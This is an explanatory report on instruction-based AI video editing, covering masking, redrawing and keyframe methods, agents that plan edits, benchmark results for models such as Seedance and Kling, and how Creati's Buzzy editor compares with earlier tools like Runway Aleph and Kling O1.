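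A larger mask catches more of these side effects, but it also gives the model more to redraw. Masking a whole wall to remove a shadow, for example, replaces the original footage of the wall. The best mask is often an irregular shape that covers the object, its shadow and perhaps a separate patch of glass where it is reflected.

The software also has to follow the object through all 240 frames. If the outline jumps by a few pixels between frames, the edge of the new content shimmers. The join can show even with a perfect outline, for example if the camera adjusts its exposure halfway through the clip and the new content doesn't brighten with everything else.

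### Redrawing the whole clip

A model can skip the final blend and redraw the entire clip, using the source and the instruction as conditions, as Aurora does. Because it can change any pixel, it can remove the rose's shadow without a mask around the shadow. It can also make a red jacket cast a little red light on the presenter's chin, if it has learned that jackets do this. But it can also alter parts of the video that should stay the same, such as the chin itself.

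These errors become more likely when a request contains several edits. *CoinVE-200K* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained mostly on single edits tend to change irrelevant areas or ignore part of the request. The Tencent team assembled 200,000 pairs of videos with two to five changes each. One request is to replace a man's tank top with a white T-shirt and a thatched hut with a modern building, and to add a golden retriever.

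Their own model uses its attention mechanism to link each instruction to the part of the video it concerns, so the instruction about the T-shirt has less influence on the hut. This should reduce accidental changes. But unlike a final blend, which controls the pixels the customer receives, this method controls the information the network uses, so the model still generates the area outside all the edits.

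A user who wants to fix three flaws in a clip can ask for all three repairs at once, but the repairs may interfere with each other. If the user makes three separate requests, the model processes the whole video three times, and small errors from the first round become part of the source for the second. Editing software could avoid some of these problems by always returning to the original file and applying all the accepted changes together, but it would have to keep a record of those changes.

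Redrawing has an advantage in motion because the model generates all the frames of a clip together, so it can keep a new jacket the same colour throughout. Flicker is worst when software edits each frame separately with an image editor, because each result is plausible by itself but slightly different from the frames around it. At 24 frames a second, viewers see those differences as crawling textures or jittering labels. *Scaling Instruction-Based Video Editing* (2026), a set of conference slides, names inconsistency between frames as a major reason why instruction-based editing of videos lags behind that of images.

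### Editing one frame first

Since image editors are better than video editors, another approach is to edit one frame as a picture and then carry the change through the clip. *VINCIE-NExT* divides the job into three parts, written as probabilities:

p(Iˢ, Iᵗ, Vᵗ | Vˢ, c) = p(Iˢ | Vˢ, c) × p(Iᵗ | Iˢ, Vˢ, c) × p(Vᵗ | Iᵗ, Iˢ, Vˢ, c)

The system takes one frame from the source video, edits it according to the instruction, and then generates the finished video. In the last step, the model has the source video and both versions of the frame, so it can identify what changed and where. It also uses the same coordinates for the same position in the still picture and in every video frame, which helps it put the change in the right place.

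Users benefit from seeing a still image before they pay for a video. WaveSpeedAI, which sells access to AI models, offers this preview in a commercial editor. The customer writes a short request for each keyframe (a chosen frame that guides the edit), checks the resulting image and then has ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 Edit render the clip. The company says editing a frame is faster and cheaper than rendering a whole video. Its editor renders only the first 15 seconds of an uploaded video.

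An approved still doesn't guarantee a good clip, however. *VINCIE-NExT* redraws the whole video in its last step, so it has the same weakness as any other method that redraws. The edited frame shows the model exactly how the new product should look from one side, but if the presenter turns the bottle round, the model has to invent the back. *VINCIE-NExT* also uses the middle frame by default, which wouldn't help with a passer-by who leaves the shot after two seconds, although it can use any other frame.

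Older versions of this approach estimate how each pixel moves from frame to frame and move the edited pixels along the same paths. This works for a sticker on a laptop lid, but less well when a sleeve folds or when a hand passes in front of the sticker and the paths break off.

The picture loses more quality if the image editor decodes its result into pixels and the video model then encodes them again, because this adds a round of compression. *VINCIE-NExT* avoids this by passing the edited frame to the video model as latents. A service that combines one company's image editor with another's video model will usually have to pass ordinary image files between them.

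### Which method suits which edit?

The edits Creati advertises need different methods, and a product could combine several. Creati hasn't said which methods Buzzy uses, so the table uses published research to match each edit to the method that seems to suit it best.

| Edit Creati advertises | Suitable method | What preserves the rest | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a logo in a corner | Ordinary overlay | Exact copying | Slight loss when saving |
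| Remove a person from the background | Filling a masked area | Copying outside the mask | A leftover shadow or reflection |
| Correct eye contact | Filling a small mask around the eyes | Copying outside the mask | Flicker, especially during blinks |
| Replace a product | Editing one frame, carrying the change through, then blending with a mask | Copying outside the mask | Fingers, and sides of the product that the frame doesn't show |
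| Change the background | Filling everything except the presenter | Copying the presenter | Hair, and light from the old room |
| Adjust the lighting | Colour correction, or redrawing the clip | Nothing exact | Changes to faces and textures |
| Change a spoken line | New voice, then filling a mask around the mouth | Copying outside the mouth and jaw | Timing and expression |
| Change the camera angle | Redrawing the clip | Nothing exact | Invented scenery |

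To change the background, the software reverses the usual mask, copying the presenter unchanged and replacing everything else. This preserves the face exactly, including the light from the old room. A presenter filmed beside a sunny window will look pasted into a dim studio unless the software also relights them, which means changing the pixels it was supposed to keep.

The method for changing lighting depends on the request. Brightening a dull clip is ordinary colour correction, which applies the same calculation to every pixel and leaves edges where they were. Moving the light from left to right is much harder because shadows have to shift across faces and furniture, and a dark corner may become visible.

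The product example benefits most from combining methods. An image editor can put the new bottle into one frame, where the customer can check the label. A video model can then make the bottle move with the hand, and a final blend can restore the influencer's face from the original. But the blend only works if the redrawn hand meets the original wrist at the edge of the mask, which it won't if the model shifts the gesture's timing by even a few frames.

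### Why a new camera angle changes every pixel

According to hunted.space, Zhang advertised the ability to "switch view-angle" in the July relaunch. Filmora goes further, saying Buzzy can shift the camera left without regenerating the whole clip. Taken literally, that isn't possible for a real camera move.

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, describe a video as a partial and lossy observation of the world. What each frame shows depends on both the scene and how the camera is set up. In most edits, the user wants to change something in the scene and keep the camera as it was. When the user asks for a new angle, the scene should stay the same even though the whole frame changes.

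If a camera moves sideways by a distance *b*, an object at depth *Z* shifts across the picture by *f* × *b*/*Z* pixels, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,500 pixels and a move of 10 centimetres, a presenter 1.5 metres away shifts by 100 pixels, while a wall 5 metres away shifts by 30. The presenter therefore moves 70 pixels relative to the wall and uncovers a strip of it that was hidden.

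The other 30 pixels also matter, because the wall is no longer where it was. A mask can't help, since copying the old pixels would leave the wall in the wrong place. If the presenter moved during the shot, the software may find the hidden strip in another frame. If not, the model has to invent it, and the result can look natural but include a door that the room doesn't have.

Some "camera movements" need less work. Software can create a slow zoom by cropping each frame slightly tighter than the last and enlarging the result, which loses only some sharpness. A small pan can work the same way if the original shot is wide enough. These are probably the safest camera edits for a marketer, because the software doesn't have to guess what unseen parts of the room look like.

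A model needs suitable training examples to make true camera edits. Aurora's training data had none, and Yu and colleagues left out camera edits when they tested Aurora on a general benchmark. An editor may therefore remove objects well but still be poor at moving the camera.

### Why a new spoken line needs more than pictures

Aurora takes in and produces video frames without sound. Changing a jacket requires only new frames, because the software can copy the original soundtrack onto the edited video. But Creati's request to give a presenter's script "a different phrasing" also requires new speech.

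The new speech has to sound like the presenter, recorded in the same room and at the same distance from the microphone. If music is playing under the old speech, the software has to separate the two first, or the music will jump at the edit. The mouth and jaw then have to match the new sounds, as do the cheeks and throat for some sounds, so a mask around the lips alone would be too small.

New dialogue can also run longer than the original. At 150 words a minute, six extra words take 2.4 seconds, or about 58 frames that the original video doesn't contain. An editor can make the new voice talk faster, cut away to a product shot or generate additional footage of the presenter. In generated footage, the presenter's hands and body have to move believably for more than two seconds, then return to the position where the old clip resumes.

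One approach is to use a separate tool for each part. *VideoAgent* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes transcription, voice synthesis and lip-sync generation in a library of more than thirty tools. The alternative is a base model that generates sound and picture together. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, Seedance 2.0 does this, and it can alter the audio, regions, characters and actions in an existing video. Generating sound and picture together should help the lips match the voice. Separate tools make it easier to leave the rest of the face untouched, because a lip-sync tool doesn't need to redraw the whole scene.

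### The agent that prepares an edit

A request like "make it look more expensive" doesn't specify which object to change or how. Chat-based editors can use an agent to work this out before instructing the video model. A complete agent would interpret the request, find the target, choose a suitable model and check the finished clip. Aurora is a well-documented example of the first two of these steps.

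Its agent is a vision-language model, which can take in both pictures and text. It uses the source video and the request to fill in a plan with four fields. The first two are a clearer version of the instruction and a label for the type of task, such as removal or replacement. The other two are optional and hold a query for an image search and a phrase that identifies the area to mask.

Suppose a shop owner asks Aurora to replace product A with "our latest B model", the request in Creati's announcement. The agent might rewrite this as an instruction to replace the white bottle in the woman's right hand and keep her grip and movements. It would label the task as a replacement and could use "white bottle in right hand" as the mask phrase. Aurora can search the web for a photo of the new bottle and pick one image from the results, but it doesn't search if the owner has supplied a photo.

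That search helps with famous things, such as the Heineken neon sign and Burberry check scarf that Yu and colleagues use as examples. It is less useful to a small business whose new bottle isn't online yet, and it could easily return last year's packaging. For Creati's target customers, uploading a product photo is safer.

To find the target, Aurora passes the mask phrase to two existing programs. Grounding DINO locates the object that matches the phrase, and Segment Anything traces its outline. Aurora uses the outline to make a masked image, which it gives to the video model as one more reference picture. It doesn't use the mask to copy the original pixels back afterwards, so the mask helps the model find the right bottle but doesn't stop it from changing the table. An editor that lets users highlight an area could work the same way, so having a highlighting tool doesn't prove that the rest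 of the frame will stay unchanged.

Yu and colleagues first trained the agent on 25,000 examples of good plans, made by shortening clear instructions or making them vaguer, and 10,000 examples of choosing a reference image. They then trained it on 1,800 pairs of plans, one better than the other, to make the better plan more likely relative to the worse one than it is in a frozen copy of the agent. The pairs cover mistakes such as searching for an object that is already in the video, writing a mask phrase that is too vague, or dropping one of the user's conditions while rewriting the request.

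The agent considerably improved Aurora's results on a benchmark that Yu and colleagues designed around incomplete requests, where an agent should help most. It also improved two other video models' results overall but made one of them worse at removing objects, so a plan that works for one model doesn't always work for another. The training compared plans, not finished clips, so the agent never learned from failed edits.

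Aurora's agent doesn't choose a video model, because Aurora always uses the same one. VideoAgent is more useful here because its agent breaks the request into tasks, picks tools that can do them and puts the tools in order. For a new spoken line, it might run transcription, then voice synthesis, then lip-sync. The system then checks that the chain has no loops, covers the whole request and joins only compatible tools. A language model corrects any faults. Zhou and colleagues report high success rates for assembling these workflows, but a correctly assembled workflow can still produce unconvincing lip movements.

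A person or a program therefore has to check the result. *VIVID* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that let a coding agent inspect the video it has rendered, go back to the source and try again. On a benchmark of 100 editing tasks, the agent's average score fell from 58.6% to 44.0% without that inspection. The tasks involve choosing shots, ordering clips, adapting footage and correcting faults, so the result doesn't directly measure the value of checking generated pixels. But the case for checking generated video is at least as strong, because a generative model can introduce faults that a cut can't.

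An agent that checks a local edit by looking at ten evenly spaced frames from a 240-frame clip sees one frame in every 24, so it has only a one-in-eight chance of noticing a face that distorts for three frames. A simple program could much more reliably compare the area outside the mask in every frame with the original, but it couldn't judge whether the new bottle looks right. A careful editor would use both checks and still show the customer the clip before replacing the old version.

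### What is known about Buzzy's technology

Filmora found that Buzzy ran on Seedance and Kling for video and used OpenAI's GPT Image 2.0 for still images. Zhang describes the July version as a canvas with a "multi-model agent", which suggests it can send different jobs to different models. Creati also reportedly trained its own small model on human feedback to interpret edits.

A small model makes sense for that role. Yu and colleagues built Aurora's planning agent by training only a lightweight add-on to an existing model with 8 billion parameters. A startup could do something similar for far less than it costs to train a video generator. If Buzzy records which edits its customers keep and which they undo, Creati could also use those records as training feedback. These points don't establish that Buzzy's model resembles Aurora's or that Creati trains it on customers' choices.

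Creati has not published how Buzzy makes the edit itself. The most likely arrangement is that Creati's software interprets the request and a rented model redraws the clip. Seedance 2.0 already has editing functions that Creati could use, and Buzzy also restyles whole clips, which requires redrawing them. One user reported a 14-second upload limit, which is close to WaveSpeedAI's 15-second limit for an editor built on Seedance 2.0 Edit. The similarity is weak evidence, because other models also have short limits and short limits save money.

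Buzzy might still blend the original pixels back in after the model finishes, at least for small repairs. That would justify the comparison with Photoshop much better than redrawing alone. The option to highlight an area is consistent with this, but equally consistent with treating the highlight as a hint, as Aurora does with its mask.

Resolution could help show how Buzzy keeps the rest of a video unchanged. If Buzzy sends a 1080p clip to a model that returns 720p, the returned frames have fewer than half as many pixels. Buzzy could then restore the lost detail in unedited areas, such as a wall, only by copying from the original file.

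A customer could test whether Buzzy copies the untouched pixels or redraws the whole scene. They would film a still scene on a tripod, ask Buzzy to change one small object, and use a video editor to subtract the result from the original. If Buzzy copies the pixels, the difference should be almost black away from the object, apart from faint noise from saving the file. If a model has redrawn the scene, the outlines of other objects will probably show.

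## How well do such edits work?

Nobody seems to have published an independent test of Buzzy. Filmora's review comes closest, but it doesn't give a success rate or the number of attempts, or compare frames before and after an edit.

Researchers have tested comparable editors, including versions of the Seedance and Kling models that Buzzy offers. Their results give a rough idea of what a tool built on those models can do. Creati's own software could improve on those results, for example by clarifying vague requests or restoring the original pixels afterwards. It could also worsen them by sending a job to an unsuitable model.

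### What people saw in 5,049 edits

Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VEFX-Bench*, had trained annotators compare 5,049 edited clips with the original videos and the instructions. The edits came from four commercial systems (Grok Imagine, Kling Omni, Wan 2.6 and Luma Ray2), several open models, and pipelines that chain specialised tools together. Each clip got three separate scores from 1 to 4:

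- **Following the instruction.** A 4 means that the clip contains everything the instruction asked for. A 1 means that the edit failed or did something unrelated.
- **Visual quality.** A 4 means a clear, stable picture, and a 1 means a clip that is close to unusable.
- **Preservation.** A 4 means no clearly visible change outside the edit, a 3 means one such change, and a 2 means two or three, or one large change to the background. A 1 means that the editor changed things all over the scene.

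41.2% of the edits got the lowest score for following the instruction, and 28.1% got the highest. Visual quality was much better, with 78.6% scoring 3 or 4. The typical failure is therefore a good-looking clip without the requested change. This is less harmful than a distorted face, but it still uses up an attempt.

| Type of edit | Following the instruction | Visual quality | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
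| Camera angle | 1.76 | 3.20 | 2.41 |
| Movement of an object or person | 2.00 | 3.39 | 3.06 |
| Number of objects | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.81 |
| Camera movement | 2.31 | 3.28 | 2.69 |
| Attributes, such as colour | 2.35 | 3.16 | 2.63 |
| Creative edits | 2.41 | 3.21 | 2.22 |
| Individual objects or people | 2.51 | 3.14 | 2.82 |
| Visual effects | 2.58 | 3.32 | 2.89 |
| Style | 2.87 | 3.14 | 2.23 |

The preservation column matters most for Creati's claim. Edits to individual objects or people, the category closest to removing a passer-by or replacing a product, averaged 2.82, which is slightly worse than one clear unwanted change per clip. Many clips may have been spotless and some badly damaged, but an editor that reliably left the rest of the frame alone would score much better.

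In one sample edit, the instruction was to replace a man's black-rimmed glasses with gold aviator sunglasses and keep his face the same. The editor replaced the glasses but also altered other details of his face, the lighting and the background, so the clip scored only 2 for preservation. In another sample, the editor added a picture of a red sports car to a man's T-shirt and changed nothing else. That clip scored 4 for preservation but 2 for visual quality, because the picture, which looked fine in a single frame, didn't stay properly attached to the shirt as the man moved.

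When a new group of annotators rescored 550 of the clips, their preservation scores matched the originals 72.2% of the time, compared with 87.2% for visual quality. About one in twelve pairs of preservation scores differed by at least two points. Annotators had to choose the lower score when a clip matched two descriptions, which brings the results down a little.

The 41.2% failure rate probably overstates how often a Buzzy customer's edits would fail. Almost a quarter of the edits tested were camera changes, which are unusually hard, and some of the systems in the sample were weak. The results also date from April 2026, and video models have improved since.

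### Three edits in one request

*CoVEBench* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task. Its 626 instructions average about three edits each, and its 416 source clips last 3 to 21 seconds. In one example, the editor must change the black background behind an espresso machine to a white wall, add a glass cup on each side of the existing one, fill both new cups with coffee, and keep everything else the same.

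Qwen3.5, an AI model that can take in video, then answered a checklist of questions about each result. For the new cups, it checked whether there were exactly three, whether they stood in a row, whether all had double walls, and whether any were floating or badly blurred. An edit counted as complete only if the clip passed every question about that edit, including those about realism.

By this standard, Wan 2.7 completed 56.9% of edits and HappyHorse 1.0 completed 55.2%. Both are closed models, which customers can use but not download. The best open model, OmniWeaving, completed 30.1%. The test had roughly 1,900 edits, so the difference between Wan and HappyHorse could easily be chance, but their lead over OmniWeaving is too large for chance to explain.

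The strict scoring explains much of the low completion rate. Wan 2.7 passed 82.0% of the questions about whether the edit had happened and 80.0% of those about realism. If each edit had one question of each kind and the answers were independent, Wan would complete about 66% of edits. Many edits have more than two questions, which lowers the rate further.

Qwen3.5 seems to be a reasonable judge. Wu and colleagues had people answer the same questions for 100 edited clips, and the model gave the same answers more than 93% of the time. But an edit with four questions has four chances of a wrong answer. If the disagreements were independent, the model and a person would agree on all four only about 75% of the time. Some of these errors cancel out across a large test, so the overall rates are more reliable than the results for individual edits.

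Some of the researchers work on the Kling team at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. They tested two closed rivals to Kling but not Kling itself. Their results therefore leave out a model that Buzzy offers and that did well in other tests, though this doesn't make the scores wrong.

### Making the edit and keeping the rest

An editor can preserve a video perfectly by leaving it unchanged. The open model VACE came close to this in CoVEBench, where it completed only 9.7% of edits but scored 81.7 out of 100 for preservation. Ditto, another open model, completed 26.5% and scored 58.0.

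A plausible reason for this trade-off is that a model that sticks closely to the source video tends to keep what the user wanted to change. A model that departs more freely is more likely to make the change, but also more likely to redraw the presenter's face.

Preservation scores therefore mean little on their own. Gao and colleagues deal with this by combining their three scores in a way that punishes a failed edit:

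overall = 1 + 3 × (i² × r × e)^(1/4)

Here *i*, *r* and *e* are the scores for instruction following, visual quality and preservation, each rescaled from 0 to 1. Squaring *i* gives instruction following twice the weight of either other score. An editor that returns the clip unchanged scores 1 for instruction following and 4 for the other two. The ordinary average of those scores is 3, but the formula gives 1, the lowest possible result. A correct edit with one unwanted change elsewhere gets 3.7.

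Better models can reduce the trade-off. The open model Lucy completed about as many edits as Ditto but scored 86.1 for preservation, 28 points higher than Ditto. The two closed models did well on both measures, though there was still some trade-off between them. Wan 2.7 passed more of the questions about carrying out the instruction, while HappyHorse scored higher for preservation (92.7, compared with 87.9).

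The score of 92.7 comes from an AI model's rating of how well details like the espresso machine's metallic texture survived, not from the percentage of pixels that stayed the same. CoVEBench also has a more mechanical check, which uses a neural network to compare objects that should be the same in both videos. Identical objects would score 1. Wan scored 0.815 and HappyHorse 0.823, even though this check excluded clips with large camera moves or changes of style. Saving the file again and tracing the objects slightly differently would lower the score a little, but exact copying should still come much closer to 1.

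### Seedance and Kling

Two benchmarks include both Seedance 2.0 and Kling O3. Gao and colleagues tested ten models on 300 pairs of videos and instructions, and scored the results with an automatic judge they had trained on scores from human raters. Long and colleagues, the Tencent team that built a dataset of combined edits, tested the two models on clips of 3 to 10 seconds.

| Measure | Seedance 2.0 | Kling O3 |
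|---|---|---|
| VEFX-Bench: following the instruction (1–4) | 2.81 | 3.03 |
| VEFX-Bench: visual quality (1–4) | 3.42 | 3.59 |
| VEFX-Bench: preservation (1–4) | 3.09 | 3.04 |
| Tencent test: correct edits (% of questions) | 85.3 | 86.9 |
| Tencent test: edit stays in the right place (% of questions) | 87.7 | 80.9 |
| Tencent test: preservation (% of questions) | 93.9 | 84.5 |

Both tests suggest that Kling is slightly better at carrying out the instruction and Seedance is better at preserving the rest of the video. The difference in preservation is tiny in VEFX-Bench but large in the Tencent results. Seedance looks like the safer choice for the small repairs that Creati advertises, while Kling may suit bigger changes. An agent that chose well between them could add value.

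The percentages in the Tencent test aren't comparable with Wan's 56.9% in CoVEBench. They are the share of individual questions a model passed, whereas CoVEBench requires an edit to pass all of its questions.

Even strong models make odd mistakes. In one of the Tencent examples, the task was to remove yellow corn kernels from a bowl. Kling changed the colour of the corn instead and removed a purple glass cup that should have stayed. Seedance also failed to remove the corn properly and added red beans.

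Both tests have weaknesses that matter for Creati's claim. The VEFX-Bench judge samples only four frames per second and shrinks each one to about 400,000 pixels, a fifth of a 1080p frame, so it could easily miss a brief flicker or a changed letter on a label. It was also trained on edits by Kling Omni but apparently not on any by Seedance, so it may be better at spotting Kling's faults.

The judge's scores follow human scores fairly well. For preservation, the rank correlation is 0.72, where 1 means that both sets of scores put the clips in the same order. Gao and colleagues also report that the judge puts pairs of edits in the right order 87% of the time, but this overstates the judge's accuracy because they count the judge as correct on every pair that people scored equally.

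Seedance's overall rank in VEFX-Bench is especially uncertain. It came fourth on the combined score, behind Kling O3, Kling o1 and Runway Gen-4.5, but restrictions on the service kept it from completing all the tasks. The researchers adjusted its three separate scores for the missing clips but did not adjust the combined score, which determines the ranking.

Some of the VEFX-Bench researchers work for Visko or Abaka AI, but neither company has a model in the ranking. The conflict of interest is therefore milder than in the Tencent test, whose researchers had trained their own model on the same kinds of edit as the test contains. That model came first for correct edits and for keeping them in the right place. Long and colleagues excluded videos in which one object heavily covers another, so their test probably leaves out one of the hardest parts of replacing a product in someone's hand.

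Neither test covers Seedance 2.5, which Buzzy added in July. It may well do better than Seedance 2.0.

### Do camera edits work after all?

VEFX-Bench suggests that AI editors are very poor at changing the camera angle, but other tests are more encouraging. *VINCIE-NExT* includes results for Runway Aleph, a commercial editor, on OpenVE-Bench, a set of 431 clips. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each edit from 1 to 5. Aleph's best category was camera edits, at 4.53, while the best open model in the comparison scored only 2.06.

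The most likely explanation is that how well camera edits work depends heavily on the model. VEFX-Bench didn't include edits made by Aleph, but it did include edits made by specialised open tools for moving the camera, which may have lowered the average. The two benchmarks also score edits differently. OpenVE-Bench combines instruction following with visual quality and consistency, so a good-looking clip can earn points even when the camera ends up in the wrong place.

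*Goku* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that commercial models handle camera movement fairly well. Its benchmark has 1,000 test cases, again with clips of 3 to 10 seconds. Runway Gen-4 scored 0.89 out of 1 for camera movement and Luma Ray3 scored 0.87. But the scoring software only measured how the picture moved from frame to frame, so it could confirm that a shot panned to the right without checking whether the newly visible part of the room was plausible.

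The results for other edits are mixed. In OpenVE-Bench, Aleph scored 4.16 for removing things and 4.18 for changing them, but only 2.78 for adding them and 2.62 for changing the background. The weak background score is surprising, because background changes were among the easiest edits for open models in CoVEBench. Long and colleagues list the same scores for Runway in the six categories they cover, but these appear to be the same results published twice, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

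One of Liang and colleagues' results is encouraging for Creati's product-replacement example. Runway scored 0.87 for following instructions when it had to add or swap an object using a reference picture, compared with 0.76 for edits based on text alone. The two groups of tasks were different, so the picture may not explain the whole gap, but it makes sense that a photo of the new bottle would help more than a description.

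Their test is less useful for judging preservation because its background score comes from VBench, a set of measures for generated video. A background can look steady throughout a clip but differ from the one in the source video. Gao and colleagues point out that VBench isn't designed for editing, which requires comparing the result with the source.

Researchers from ByteDance helped write *VINCIE-NExT*, and Liang and colleagues' team includes people from Tencent. Both groups had an interest in the results because they were promoting their own models. Liang and colleagues asked 30 people to rate edited videos, and their model won, but that comparison included no commercial models. The ranking of Runway and Luma against the others is based on automatic scores.

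### What a 57% success rate means for a user

Wan 2.7 completed 57% of edits in CoVEBench. If an editor succeeds at that rate and each attempt is independent, a user would need about 1.8 attempts per edit on average (1/0.57). A request with three edits would be completed correctly on the first attempt about 19% of the time (0.57 × 0.57 × 0.57).

This is good enough to support Creati's basic argument for repairing clips. If 5% of new clips are usable, as Zhang says, such an editor would cut the average number of attempts per good clip from 20 to about 2.7, including the original generation. If one in three is usable, the average would fall only from 3 to 2.2.

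At this success rate, fixing three flaws in a clip takes about the same number of attempts whether the user requests the repairs together or separately. Requesting all three at once, and repeating the request until everything works, takes 5.4 attempts on average. Fixing one flaw at a time and keeping each success takes 5.3.

Fixing one thing at a time probably works less well than that in practice. Wu and colleagues found a completion rate of 30.6% for edits made together and 23.7% for edits made one after another. Later edits often overwrote earlier ones, and visual faults built up. If Wan 2.7's completion rate fell by the same proportion, it would be about 44%, and three separate repairs would take an average of 6.8 attempts.

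Assuming that attempts are independent also overstates how much retrying helps, because some requests are probably beyond a model however often the user repeats them. In an extreme case, a model could always manage 57% of requests and never manage the other 43%, so its average would be the same but retrying would never help. A user who has failed three times with the same wording would probably do better to change the request or the model.

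The 57% figure could be too high or too low for Buzzy. The CoVEBench requests are complicated, and the three open models that the researchers examined more closely did worse as the number of edits rose, so a request to fix one small thing may succeed more often. But the 57% doesn't account for damage elsewhere in the clip. If one in five otherwise successful edits spoiled something else, the rate would fall to 46% and the user would need an average of 2.2 attempts per edit.

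The benchmarks also focus on deliberate changes, such as a new shirt or a different background. Repairing a glitch in AI-generated footage is slightly different because the model has to identify the glitch as a mistake, and if the same model produced the footage, it could repeat the error.

All of these calculations assume the user notices when an edit has gone wrong. A slightly different logo on a presenter's mug is harder to spot than a changed background, and a business that misses it may publish the clip.

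### What Buzzy's users report

The two hunted.space pages together have fewer than 40 launch comments, and only about five seem to come from people who had used Buzzy. One person noticed that characters' clothes stayed the same from shot to shot, and another liked the mood of "the reel", but they were probably describing Creati's own samples, which show results the company chose.

Only two comments directly address how well editing works. The hunted.space comment about saving on reshoots suggests that at least some edits were good enough to replace new footage. The complaint on the other hunted.space page about small details in complex scenes points to much the same weakness as the benchmarks. Neither user says how many attempts an edit took or whether anything else in the picture changed.

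Someone from a small advertising agency asked how long a real revision cycle takes. That depends on the model's success rate as well as its speed. If an edit takes five minutes and works 57% of the time, getting a good result takes nearly nine minutes on average, plus the time to check each attempt.

These comments make it unlikely that Buzzy fails completely, but it could be very good or fairly mediocre. People who tried it and gave up had little reason to comment.

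### Is it precise "at the pixel level"?

None of these tests can confirm Creati's phrase if it is meant literally. VEFX-Bench can give an edit its top score for preservation despite "imperceptible pixel-level differences". That standard makes sense for advertising, where viewers only care about what they can see. A weaker claim, that Buzzy makes the requested change and leaves everything else looking the same, is easier to compare with the evidence.

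| Edit Creati advertises | Closest results | Support for the weaker claim |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a person or object | Runway Aleph: 4.16 out of 5. Best open model in CoVEBench: 59% | Fairly good, though other things may change |
| Replace a product | Best open model in CoVEBench: 52%. Runway with reference pictures: 0.87 out of 1 | Moderate for simple shots, weak for a product in a moving hand |
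| Change the background | Best open model in CoVEBench: 80%. Runway Aleph: 2.62 out of 5 | Mixed |
| Change the camera angle | Human scores in VEFX-Bench: 1.76 out of 4. Runway Aleph's camera edits: 4.53 out of 5 | Depends on the model, and every pixel changes anyway |
| Adjust the lighting | No separate score in CoVEBench, which counts it as a background edit | Little evidence |
| Correct eye contact | Only broad scores for changing a person's attributes | Unknown |
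| Change a spoken line | None | Unknown |
| Add a logo | None needed if the software uses an ordinary overlay | Strong for an overlay, weaker if a model redraws the logo |

The CoVEBench percentages in the table are useful mainly for comparing types of edit. Eight of OmniWeaving's ten category scores are higher than its overall completion rate, so CoVEBench probably calculates the two differently.

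Among the edits that need a generative model, removal has the strongest evidence that it works. It is also one of the easiest for a customer to check, because they can see whether the passer-by is gone, though leftover shadows and reflections need a closer look.

Product replacement, Creati's main example for businesses, is more doubtful. Open models were worse at replacing things than at changing a background. Wu and colleagues noticed that closed models often blend new objects in badly, making them look like stickers on top of the footage. This would be a serious fault in an advertisement, where viewers are meant to look at the product.

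The biggest gap in these tests is speech. The AI models that wrote CoVEBench's instructions were told not to ask for any changes to sound, and the scores in the other benchmarks cover only the picture. A business that wants to change what a presenter says therefore has no published success rate to go on, either for Buzzy or for the models tested. It would have to try the edit on its own footage and check both the sound and the picture.

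## Was Buzzy the first of its kind, and who competes with it?

When Creati launched Buzzy in April 2026, Runway, Luma AI, Kuaishou and Adobe already offered tools that edited existing footage from typed requests. Buzzy could still have been first at something, depending on what Creati meant. The Buzzy release calls the product the "world's first AI Video Photoshop" and describes "a new category of video editing" in which people modify any video "simply by chatting". Creati chose the name "AI Video Photoshop", but the claim about a new category of chat-based editing is factual, so an earlier product could disprove it. The comparison with Photoshop also implies that no earlier editor could change one detail of a video while leaving the rest exactly the same.

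### The Photoshop comparison

Creati cautiously describes Buzzy as "what it calls" the first AI Video Photoshop. It may well have been the first company to use those words for a product, but the comparison was older. TechRadar's *Luma Labs' new Modify Video tool can reimagine scenes without reshooting* had already written that Luma AI's Modify Video, which came out in June 2025, "does for videos something like the best Photoshop tools do for images".

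Adobe, which owns Photoshop, added video editing by typed instructions to Firefly in December 2025. It was responding to the same complaint that Zhang made four months later. fxguide's *Adobe Firefly doubles down on control, choice, and scale* describes it as the frustration of "having to throw away a great take just to fix a small problem".

### Typed edits before April 2026

Changing a video with a written request goes back at least to Gen-1, an early generative video model from the American company Runway. Gen-1 could turn a suburban yard into a fiery hellscape or live action into claymation while keeping the original shapes and movements, according to *Text-Driven Video Alteration*. It restyled whole scenes, so it was poorly suited to repairing footage.

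Local edits followed in November 2023, when the startup Pika announced Pika 1.0. Tom's Guide reported in *Pika Labs new generative AI video tool unveiled* that users could edit an existing clip by painting over an object or person. They could change clothing and add characters or props, according to Analytics India Magazine.

Meta announced Movie Gen in October 2024. It could add, remove or replace parts of a video from a text request alone, but customers couldn't buy it. Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle said only that a consumer version wouldn't arrive that year, according to Axios' *Meta unveils advanced video-creation AI* (2024).

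Products became available to users during 2025. The dates in the table come from Product Hunt's *Pika*, Luma AI's *Introducing Modify Video* (2025), Runway (2025), Kuaishou (2025) and PetaPixel's *Adobe Wants to Make Editing AI Videos More Like Editing Real Videos* (2025).

| Product | Date | Edits offered |
|---|---|---|
| Pikadditions | 10 February 2025 | Insert something from an image |
| Pikaswaps | 23 February 2025 | Swap one object or person for another |
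| Luma Modify Video | 2 June 2025 | Change clothes, faces, props or skies; restyle the whole scene |
| Runway Aleph | 25 July 2025 | Add, remove or change objects; change the camera angle, style or lighting |
| Kling O1 | 1 December 2025 | Remove passers-by, swap clothes, change the time of day, restyle the whole scene |
| Adobe Firefly's Prompt to Edit | 16 December 2025 | Add or remove objects; change the background, lighting or camera movement |

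xAI's Grok Imagine probably belongs on this list too. Gao and colleagues included its edits in their April 2026 results, so it must have been able to edit video before then.

The closest match to Buzzy is Kuaishou's Kling O1. Kuaishou promised to turn complex editing into "a simple, conversational experience", with requests such as "remove passersby" and no need to draw masks by hand. It also promised changes at the "pixel level" and cheaper advertising shoots. Five months later, Creati's release also described conversational editing, removing unwanted people from the background and pixel-level changes, for much the same customers. Buzzy's video generator ran partly on Kling models, so some of the resemblance may come from the technology.

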